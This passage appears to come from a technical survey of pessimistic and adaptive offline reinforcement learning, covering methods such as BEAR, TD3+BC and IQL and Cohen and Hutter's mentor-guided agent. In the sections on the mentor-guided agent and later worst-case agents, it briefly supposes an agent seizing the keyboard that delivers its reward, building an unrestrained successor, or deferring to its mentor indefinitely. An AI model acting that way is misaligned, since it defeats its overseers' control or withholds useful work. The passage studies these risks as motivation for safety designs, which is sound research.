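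A learner that matches the demonstrator's frequencies also gets through 0.1% of the time, whereas one that matches only the support can take the right door every time, because it can learn from the record where each door leads. Loosening the frequency constraint helps only a little. With a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence from the demonstrator at each junction, the learner can take the right door about 72% of the time and get through in about 4% of attempts. If the demonstrator had taken the right door 95% of the time, the same limit would let the learner take it every time. Distribution matching therefore reduces performance most when the demonstrator is poor.

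Support matching has a different weakness. It treats all allowed actions alike, however little evidence there is for them. Option C in the previous section made up 0.8% of the record. A threshold of 1% excludes it, but a threshold of 0.5% allows it, and a learner without pessimism would then choose it. Like CQL's correction, the threshold depends on proportions, so a larger record with the same proportions would not change which actions it allows.

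*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* argues for support matching and criticises BCQ for staying too close to the demonstrator's frequencies. Its method, BEAR, is meant to exclude any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. In the paper's bound on the resulting loss, a higher threshold reduces the error from poorly covered states and actions but increases the loss from excluding good actions.

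BEAR can't apply the threshold directly because the behaviour policy is unknown. Instead, it compares a few actions from the learned policy with a few from the data, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. With so few samples, the statistic depends mostly on whether the two groups lie in the same region and hardly at all on how often each action occurs. The evidence for this comes from simulations rather than a proof.

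In tests on simulated robots, BEAR did well with random data, expert data, and a million steps from a partly trained agent. On the partly trained agent's data, it consistently beat BCQ, which often scored about the same as imitation. BCQ did poorly on random data, while a learner with no constraint often did well because no action was unfamiliar. The unconstrained learner failed on expert data. Replacing BEAR's statistic with KL divergence, which developers use to limit how far training moves a language model, gave worse results on the partly trained agent's data, even after tuning by hand. BEAR did not entirely remove the underlying problem, since its performance sometimes still declined in long training runs.

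### Adding an imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, saw no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of closeness over another, so they chose a very simple one. They took TD3, a standard online algorithm, and changed the line of code that trains its policy. The new method, TD3+BC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

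The first term rewards actions with high estimated values. The second is behavioural cloning, or imitation, which penalises the squared distance from the recorded action $a$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The only other change was to rescale the measurements that make up each state. On D4RL, TD3+BC matched the best methods then available in less than half the computing time. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a strong baseline.

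Under this formula, if the estimated value rises with slope $g$ as the action increases, the best choice is $a+\lambda g/2$. The agent therefore moves furthest from the recorded action where the Q-network predicts the largest gain. The method does not account for how many examples support that prediction.

Averaging causes another problem. Suppose half of the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle (an action of −1) and half steered right (+1). The average squared distance from their actions is 1 for a policy that drives straight ahead (0), and 2 for one that always steers to the same side. Minimizing the imitation term alone would therefore send the car into the obstacle, which no recorded driver did. The Q-values have to outweigh that term to prevent the crash.

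The main argument for TD3+BC is practical, since every extra setting needs tuning, which is hard to do without trying the policy in the environment. When Fujimoto and Gu removed incidental features of CQL, such as a first phase of pure imitation, its performance fell sharply on many tasks. They also found that with every offline method they examined, including their own, a policy with a good average could do very badly in some episodes, and its performance depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies trained online were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies drift into unfamiliar states, which can happen even when each separate action is limited.

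### Never evaluating an unseen action

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC all ask the Q-network about actions that the learned policy proposes, and these may differ slightly from any in the record. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced, uses only recorded actions in training. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

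where the weight $w$ is $\tau$ if the recorded action is better than $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ if it is worse. At $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. At $\tau=0.9$, the better actions count nine times as much, which moves $V$ towards the best of them. The Bellman target is then $r+\gamma V(s')$, with no maximum over actions. Finally, the policy imitates the record, giving more weight to actions whose value exceeds $V$.

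The frequencies of recorded actions still matter in implicit Q-learning. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and the rest 0, then $V$ is 0.9 at $\tau=0.9$, but it drops to 0.5 if only a tenth are worth 1. The method thus falls between matching frequencies and matching support, and a higher $\tau$ moves it towards support.

Ni and colleagues point out that the quality of the recorded behaviour limits how much conservative methods can improve. A learner can recombine recorded actions, but it can't, for example, find a treatment that no doctor has tried. If the recorded behaviour is already good, the added complexity may not be worthwhile.

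### When imitation is enough

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches in theory and in practice. For tasks with a total reward of at most 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they bounded the loss from imitation by a quantity of the order of

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}$$

Here $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, $|S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient from the previous section. When the data match the best policy exactly, $C^*=1$ and the first term disappears. The second term comes from states missing from the record, and in the worst case no method can do better.

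If $C^*$ is only 1.01 and $H$ is 100, the first term is 0.5, half of the possible reward, and more data do not reduce it. The corresponding bound for a pessimistic learner keeps shrinking as data accumulate. Data from even a flawless expert can have $C^*$ above 1, for example if the agent starts from different positions than the expert did.

Reinforcement learning can also do better than imitation when there are few critical states, which are states where only a few of the available actions are good. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths, but it must line up precisely with a narrow doorway. An imitator uses its data to learn the expert's exact path across the room, whereas an agent that learns from rewards can tell that many paths are fine. This advantage disappears on a cliff edge, where every step is critical. The proof covers a simplified case in which the data include every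 action in every state.

The experiments used CQL with three random seeds. The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to grasp an object. In two of the tasks, the arm has to clear an obstruction first. All the datasets for a task are the same size. The noisy data include failed attempts.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
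|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move object, open drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Noisy data helps much more than a better algorithm. A learner with rewards can learn from failures what to avoid, and failures cover states that a perfect expert never enters. Tuning also changed which method did better. Untuned CQL did worse than imitation on nine of the eleven expert datasets. After tuning that required no new trials, it did better than imitation on eight, though sometimes only slightly.

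Kumar and colleagues also tested a more cautious method, which estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and then improves on it only once. On noisy data from seven Atari games, it did significantly worse than CQL. The usual explanation for such results, given in *Expert or not?* (2025), is that reinforcement learning can combine useful segments from several mediocre episodes.

However, noisy expert data do not guarantee an advantage over imitation. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 15 robot arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset held 10 attempts by a competent scripted policy and 100 by a noisy version of it. With correct rewards, implicit Q-learning had a higher success rate than imitation on six tasks, and CQL on only two. ATAC, a provably pessimistic method, beat imitation on nine, so the choice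 of algorithm mattered at least as much as the kind of data.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to see what offline agents learn when the recorded rewards are wrong. They replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They then trained ATAC, CQL, implicit Q-learning and two other algorithms on the 15 Meta-World records and on 15 D4RL records of simulated robots. The two others were PSPI, which also has a proof of pessimism, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. For each combination, they trained ten agents and tested each in 50 episodes, scoring it by the true reward. The study took about 16,000 training runs.

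The table shows ATAC's D4RL scores on five of the records.

| Data | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, an agent's training history | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Walker, partly trained agent | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained agent | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
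| Half-cheetah, partly trained agent and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

Hopper's true reward gives points for staying upright and moving forward, so an agent that maximised the reversed reward should fall over as soon as possible. But agents trained with the reversed reward on data from a partly trained agent stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data itself.

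The explanation combines pessimism with where the recorded episodes end. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall before training with wrong rewards, so the data contain nothing after the robot starts to fall. Suppose the reversed reward is −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Hopping forever is worth −100. An agent that valued the unknown states after a fall at zero would fall at once, but a pessimistic agent that valued them at −200 would keep hopping.

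Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem: maximise the recorded reward, whatever it is, without leaving the data's support. They say the data have a positive bias if every good solution to that problem also does well under the true reward. In that case, the agent does well even when the recorded reward is wrong.

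The constraint to stay within the data applies to the whole future, so it is stronger than a limit on each action. In a small grid world, recorded episodes ended early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached a key could stay there indefinitely. An agent that imitated the recorded actions still failed. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, reached the key with all three wrong rewards, because the key was the only place where it could stay within the data indefinitely.

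Expert data have a positive bias because the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert. Hopper and walker data often have this bias too, because longer episodes tend to be better. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so survival alone doesn't distinguish good running from bad. In the last row of the table, wrong rewards cut the score by about half, to well below the score for imitation. A varied record also weakens the effect, because it contains many ways to survive. With the true reward, ATAC did better on Hopper's training history than on the partly trained agent's data, but with the reversed reward it did much worse.

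The effect also depended on the algorithm. On the partly trained walker's data, CQL scored 81.4 with the original record and 2.0 with zero reward. Most of that drop came from removing the falls, because CQL scored only 2.1 when Li and colleagues removed them but kept the true reward. The same edit had little effect on ATAC and PSPI.

The wrong-reward experiments still made some use of the true reward. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each record and each reward and kept the one that performed best under the true reward, which a developer who had only the wrong reward could not do.

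The findings also make the previous section's comparisons of pessimistic methods harder to interpret, because many of those comparisons used Hopper. A high score on Hopper may be evidence that a method keeps the robot within the data, but only weak evidence that it uses rewards well. Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards as a control.

### Safety that comes from the data

These results are encouraging for a developer who can't specify the right reward. A pessimistic agent can do well if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. It can also learn to avoid harm without seeing examples of it, which matters in medicine, where nobody should injure patients to collect data.

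Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks in which a robot should avoid hazards. They deleted every unsafe step from the records and ran ATAC unchanged. It stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safe method for each task did so on seven. But in some tasks that involved circling, ATAC reached almost six times the limit. The theory guarantees safety only if some safe policy stays within the remaining data, and deleting unsafe steps doesn't ensure that such a policy exists.

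The protection an agent gets from staying close to recorded behaviour depends on the quality of the data. Li and colleagues had to remove Hopper's recorded falls because an agent could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling. Similarly, if the record is full of harmful actions, a constraint that keeps the agent close to the record works against the developer.

The point at which recording stops also matters. The Meta-World results depended on changing the environment to end each episode when the robot succeeded and to mark the success as final. In the original version, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. Other conventions could produce a harmful bias. Suppose intensive care records stop when a patient leaves the unit, and a developer deletes the last step of each record. Patients who recover quickly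 have short records, and those who stay ill have long ones. An agent that tries to stay within the data would then favour treatment that keeps patients in intensive care.

Correcting the rewards may not solve such a problem, because an agent that is robust to wrong rewards also responds less to right ones. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling a record with new rewards will not easily remove social biases from what an agent learns, so the developer has to change which steps the record contains.

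## The case for worst-case planning with a mentor

The methods described so far judge an action by how well the record covers it in similar states. But a general-purpose agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, and its world may be non-stationary, with rewards or dynamics that change over time. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved that pessimism can make even a very capable agent safe under these conditions, provided the agent is idealised and has a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose an action whenever the agent asks.

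This agent learns as it acts, from one unbroken run of experience, so it is not an offline learner. Its position is similar, though, because it can't safely test an action that might be catastrophic. Its designers can't simply forbid catastrophes either, because the world is too complex for them to define every bad outcome in advance. Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids failures nobody has described to it.

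### Choosing a plan

The agent works with a countable set of *world-models*. Each one gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the agent's next action and its entire history. A world-model can therefore describe a drug that stops working after ten years, or a world in which no state ever recurs. The agent starts with a prior belief $w(\nu)$ in each model $\nu$ and updates it by Bayes' rule:

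$$w(\nu\mid h)\;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k}\nu(o_k,r_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

Here $h$ is the history, and $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward at step $k$. Belief shifts toward the models that predicted the past well.

The agent then ranks the models by belief and takes them from the top until their combined share exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It follows the policy with the best worst case over that set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$:

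$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

$V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ would earn from now on if $\nu$ were true, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has four models and two plans.

| World-model | Belief | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
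| 4 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the new plan, which is worth about 0.82 on average. With $\beta=0.85$, the pessimist considers only the first two models and makes the same choice. With $\beta=0.95$, it must also consider the third, which lowers the new plan's worst case to 0.10, so it chooses the familiar plan. Once a model is in the set, its probability makes no difference, so a model with 8% of the belief can make the agent reject a plan that does very well under models with 90%.

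The cut-off at $\beta$ keeps the agent from being too pessimistic. Without it, the agent would have to guard against every model the evidence had not completely ruled out. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

### Asking the mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids experiments, so new experience has to come from the mentor. The agent keeps a second set of beliefs, about the mentor's policy, and updates them each time the mentor acts. At every step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help if this figure exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. If the pessimistic value is 0.70, the mentor's figure is 0.80, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2,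 the agent has a 5% chance of asking.

The agent also asks the mentor whenever even the best plan has a worst-case value of zero. The designers have to keep real rewards above some small positive number for this to happen only finitely often. Zero reward then occurs only in the models' predictions.

Many other schemes have a person watch the agent and step in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter object that an overseer may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. In their scheme, the mentor only has to act safely when asked.

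### What the agent achieves

All the theorems assume that the agent's world-models include the true world and that its mentor-models include the mentor's true policy.

Under those assumptions, the value of the pessimistic policy at least approaches the value of the mentor's policy, with probability 1. Roughly, the models that stay in the set eventually predict accurately the results of any policy that the agent keeps observing. If the mentor's policy remained better by a lasting margin, the agent would keep asking the mentor, and the worst-case estimates would eventually reflect what it observed. The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to catch up. It also compares the two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent that had ruined its prospects early could easily satisfy it, because the mentor's policy would be evaluated from the same bad situation.

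The probability that the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero, but this alone doesn't limit the number of requests. If the probability at step $t$ is $1/t$, for example, the expected number of requests grows without bound.

The safety result covers unprecedented events that a program can check for within certain limits on time and memory. For any such event, a high enough $\beta$ makes it as likely as desired that either the event never happens or the mentor, not the agent, takes the action that first causes it.

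Such an agent does more than copy its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, its long-run share of heads stays above one half. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that a program within the limits can identify those actions. The agent therefore behaves much like a support-matching learner, with the mentor as demonstrator.

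### Why precedent matters

The safety proof depends on a hypothetical world model $\mu_E$, which matches the true world $\mu$ exactly until the event $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights, which Cohen and Hutter call $c_E$, keeps its prior value whatever the agent observes.

While $\mu_E$ is in the set, any plan that would make $E$ happen now has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then looks for a plan with a better worst case and asks the mentor if there is none. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or that $E$ is bad, as long as its set of world-models contains $\mu_E$. This is why $E$ has to be checkable within the limits.

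$\mu_E$ is certain to be in the set if its weight exceeds $1-\beta$. This could fail if misleading observations pushed down the weight of the truth, and of $\mu_E$ with it. But the chance that the truth's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most one in a hundred. Putting these facts together gives a bound for the agent's whole lifetime:

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

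Suppose the true world starts with a tenth of the belief, so $w(\mu)=0.1$, and $\mu_E$ starts with a hundredth of the true world's share, so $c_E=0.01$. The denominator is then 0.001. At $\beta=0.999$ the fraction equals 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. At $\beta=0.9999$ it guarantees 90%, and at $\beta=0.99999$ it guarantees 99%.

The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states. Chance affects the guarantee only through the weight of the truth, which is the same for every event, so the 99% probability applies to all events with $c_E$ of at least 0.01 at once.

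Cohen and Hutter consider the factor $w(\mu)$ less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could act for a while at the start and the evidence gathered would raise it. With $w(\mu)=0.9$, a $\beta$ of 0.9999 is enough for a guarantee of almost 99%. Experience does not raise $c_E$, however. A common kind of prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If recognising $E$ takes 20 extra bits, $c_E$ is about one millionth, and a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ within about one hundred-millionth of 1. Most catastrophes would probably take far more than 20 bits to describe.

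The theorem also covers only actions that complete $E$ immediately, a limit Cohen discusses in an Alignment Forum post (michaelcohen, 2020). Taking an action that will probably cause $E$ later is itself an event, so in principle the theorem applies to it too. But recognising such an action requires a forecast, which may take more computation than the limits allow. The post's example, "Everyone is probably about to be dead", includes a forecast.

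A less formal argument requires much less pessimism. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another, it depends on which keys someone presses. Both fit the past equally well. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard model might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would see that this plan does badly if reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter present this only as motivation, and say that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

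### What the guarantee costs

This agent is practical to run only with a very simple set of models. To plan with a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the published algorithm has to look 459 steps ahead. Even with only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, it would have to evaluate $8^{459}$ possible futures, a number with more than 400 digits. Cohen expects the most powerful approximations to use ordinary machine learning instead of exact Bayesian reasoning, and thinks they might lose the safety results. One idea in the post is to train an adversary to look for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. The theorem's guarantee would then depend on how well the adversary searches, because the agent wouldn't account for any danger the adversary missed.

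The assumption that the true world is among the models is mild if the set includes every computable world. But any agent that people can build has to use a much smaller set. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to do computations with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them. A world that contains the agent is therefore too complex to be one of its hypotheses. If the true world is missing from the set, $\mu_E$ is no longer a copy of the true world with one change, and the evidence may eliminate $\mu_E$.

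The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, because the first use of a vaccine is as unprecedented as the first use of a bioweapon. Some simple events, such as the agent's millionth step, are unavoidable. If the set includes a model in which reward is zero from that step on, every plan has a worst-case value of zero at that step, and the agent has to ask the mentor. This is a minor problem if a competent mentor is available. But in an emergency that calls for something new, the agent can't contribute anything the mentor hasn't already thought of.

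It is therefore unclear how useful the agent would be. Cohen and Hutter argue that it could outperform people, tentatively suggesting that people "very often" miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen. They expect an agent with $\beta=0.99$ to exploit such patterns, but that value is too low for the safety theorem. Even with $w(\mu)=0.9$ and $c_E=0.01$, the bound guarantees nothing until $\beta$ exceeds 0.991, and it reaches 99% only when $\beta$ is slightly above 0.9999. At that level, the agent's advantage would have to come from patterns that people miss despite almost conclusive evidence, and there are surely fewer of those.

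Cohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a person, and would need more observations before it started to act. Rohin Shah, in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter on Cohen's post, warned that the agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem rules this out, since the probability of asking falls to zero for any fixed $\beta$, but it sets no limit on how long that takes, so an agent could still defer for as long as anyone ran it. Shah also doubted that any method that knows nothing about human values could both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. But he thought people underrated the point that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

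### Uncertainty about what the designer wants

Shah compared the proposal with an earlier one, in which the robot is uncertain about its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer tests it only on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. If it follows its reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

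Inverse reward design instead treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. A candidate for the intended reward is plausible if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the written reward would produce on the test maps. Those maps had no lava, so candidates that punish lava are as plausible as candidates that reward it.

As Shah pointed out, this uncertainty doesn't protect the robot by itself. Suppose three equally likely candidates value a lava cell at −10, 0 and +10, and a path across one such cell saves two points' worth of time. On average, the shortcut is worth +2, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case over a sample of reward weights $w_i$:

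$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as how much grass and lava it crosses. The shortcut's worst case is −8, so the robot takes the longer route. A stricter version, which takes the worst case separately at each step, was more reliable in tests because it didn't need a single sample to contain the worst value for every type of terrain.

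This kind of planning needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. Suppose option A is one point better than option B under one candidate reward and three points worse under another. If B is the reference, A's worst case is −3, so the robot chooses B. If A is the reference, B's worst case is −1, so the robot chooses A. The reference becomes the fallback. If the reference is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. In the tests, the best reference was the average behaviour on the designer's maps, probably because the new maps still offered similar routes. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't require choosing a reference, since its rewards have a fixed lowest value and its fallback is the mentor.

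On simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This held even when it had no lava sensor and saw only 50 raw measurements of each cell. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the familiar terrain, which could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot has the same drawback as Cohen and Hutter's agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer further questions.

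### Later worst-case agents

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an ordinary average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If $L$ is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

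Their safety theorem is cleaner than the one from 2020. If $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. The result holds with certainty, whatever the prior weight of the true world. But each extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles the required $L$.

The agent also provably catches up with its best mentor at all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of its first $T$ steps. To do this, it starts a run of mentor-chosen actions with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and each run lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and their share would fall to 10% only after about 50 billion steps. A person could hardly fill that role, though a trusted program might.

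This agent is uncomputable and blocks harmless novelty too. Ebtekar and Cohen add two worries that also apply to the earlier design. A mentor who takes over inherits the situation the agent has created and may be unable to avoid a disaster. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests a simple version of worst-case planning. Its guardrail vetoes an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. In the test, an agent had ten options with unknown average rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a single reward exceeded a threshold. A parameter $\alpha$ set how plausible a theory had to be to count. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and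 little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent. At settings in between, where the agent could still do its job, the guardrail had no clear advantage in this small problem over a simpler one that averaged over all theories. A 95% guarantee that the true theory always counts requires a very cautious setting, with $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, because each of the 1,024 possible reward patterns started out equally likely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help limit the overcaution.

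*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Kosoy helped develop, relaxes the assumption that the truth is among the models. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one might give probabilities for the weather but not for what other people will do. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it can still average over hypotheses in the usual way. If the real world fits one of them, the agent can have a guarantee without a complete model of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. Its worst-case loss of reward, relative to the best policy, was smaller than that of standard learners. The agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so no choice can leave it in a situation it can't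 recover from.

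## The case for exploring uncertain actions and adapting

If an agent can recover from its mistakes, avoiding every unfamiliar action may lose more reward than it saves. Offline reinforcement learning rules out new trials only during training. Once deployed, the agent observes the results of its actions, and if it has a memory, it can use them to adapt. On this view, an unseen action is uncertain but not necessarily bad, and an agent that will keep receiving feedback should keep it available.

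### Turning back from a side street

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay et al., 2022) describes an agent that learns to cross a city from recorded trips. Most of the trips use main roads, but a few use a side street that looks faster. An agent without pessimism takes the side street and may get stuck. A pessimistic agent always takes the main road. An agent with a memory can start down the side street and turn back if it runs into trouble.

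Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes. The side street takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is jammed. Based on the record, the two cases are equally likely. If an agent meets a jam and turns back, it arrives after 24 minutes.

| Plan | If clear | If jammed | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Side street, whatever happens | 10 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
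| Side street, turning back from a jam | 10 | 24 | 17 | 24 |

An agent chooses the third plan only if it has a memory and aims for the best average. Without a memory, it can't follow that plan, and the main road has the better average of the other two. With a memory and a worst-case objective, it still takes the main road. Cohen and Hutter's agent is of this kind. It updates its beliefs as it acts but would avoid the side street as long as it considered a jam plausible enough. An agent with a memory that aims for the best average would try the side street whenever the chance of a clear run exceeded about 29%.

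### Averaging over possible environments

A record usually fits many environments, which agree about the recorded actions and differ about the rest. A Bayesian agent updates its prior beliefs with the record $D$ to get a posterior, a probability $P(M\mid D)$ for each possible environment $M$. It then looks for the policy with the highest average return over the posterior:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

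Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ would earn in environment $M$. A worst-case planner instead takes the set $\mathcal{M}_D$ of environments that fit the record and solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_D}J_M(\pi)$$

Many of the earlier methods amount to the second formula. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the simplest form of BCQ, which allows only recorded actions in the Bellman update. This rule has the same effect as assuming every other action leads to the lowest possible reward forever.

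Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, point out that maximising the average in the Bayesian formula is the same as solving an imaginary task they call an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. In this one, an environment is drawn at random from the posterior at the start of each episode, and the agent has to act without knowing which environment it is in, even if it can see the whole state at every step.

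After deployment, the agent's observations give it clues to that hidden fact, and it updates its beliefs as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. The best policy therefore depends on both the current state and how far these observations have shifted its beliefs. In a fully known environment, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but an agent that doesn't know its environment generally also needs a memory.

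In another example from the 2022 paper, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A photograph shows which one, but the agent sometimes misreads photographs it has never seen. If it gives the doors probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, a fixed policy that always picks the likeliest door fails 40% of the time, because it keeps trying the same locked door. An agent that remembers its failures and tries the next likeliest door each time needs 1.7 attempts on average. Choosing at random also helps an agent without a memory, but not as much. For a similar guessing game, the 2021 paper by Ghosh and colleagues shows that the best memoryless agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability it assigns to that option being correct. With these four doors, it would need about 3.4 attempts on average.

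The best policy can even choose an action that is second best in every possible environment. The 2021 paper describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. A hand-drawn map always shows the right enclosure, so the ideal policy in any particular zoo is to go straight there. But if the robot reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows of the enclosures instead, which works 95% of the time.

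Both papers prove that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount by ignoring its uncertainty in this way. The loss depends on the problem, though, and is zero if one policy is best in every plausible environment.

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained an ensemble of Q-networks and a policy that takes a weight for each network as input. During an episode, the agent lowers the weight of any network whose predictions are wrong. In the room with four doors, the agent often got out even when only one network had classified the photograph correctly. A pessimistic agent did badly in such cases because one network's error was enough to lower the value of the right door.

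The gains elsewhere were smaller. After training on data from 200 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 31% of new ones and a conservative agent solved 23%. With 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a gap no larger than the variation between training runs. On D4RL, the robot benchmark from the earlier sections, the improvement was minor. Ghosh and colleagues think the D4RL data rarely leave several distinct strategies open, so the agent has little to find out.

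### An arm nobody has pulled

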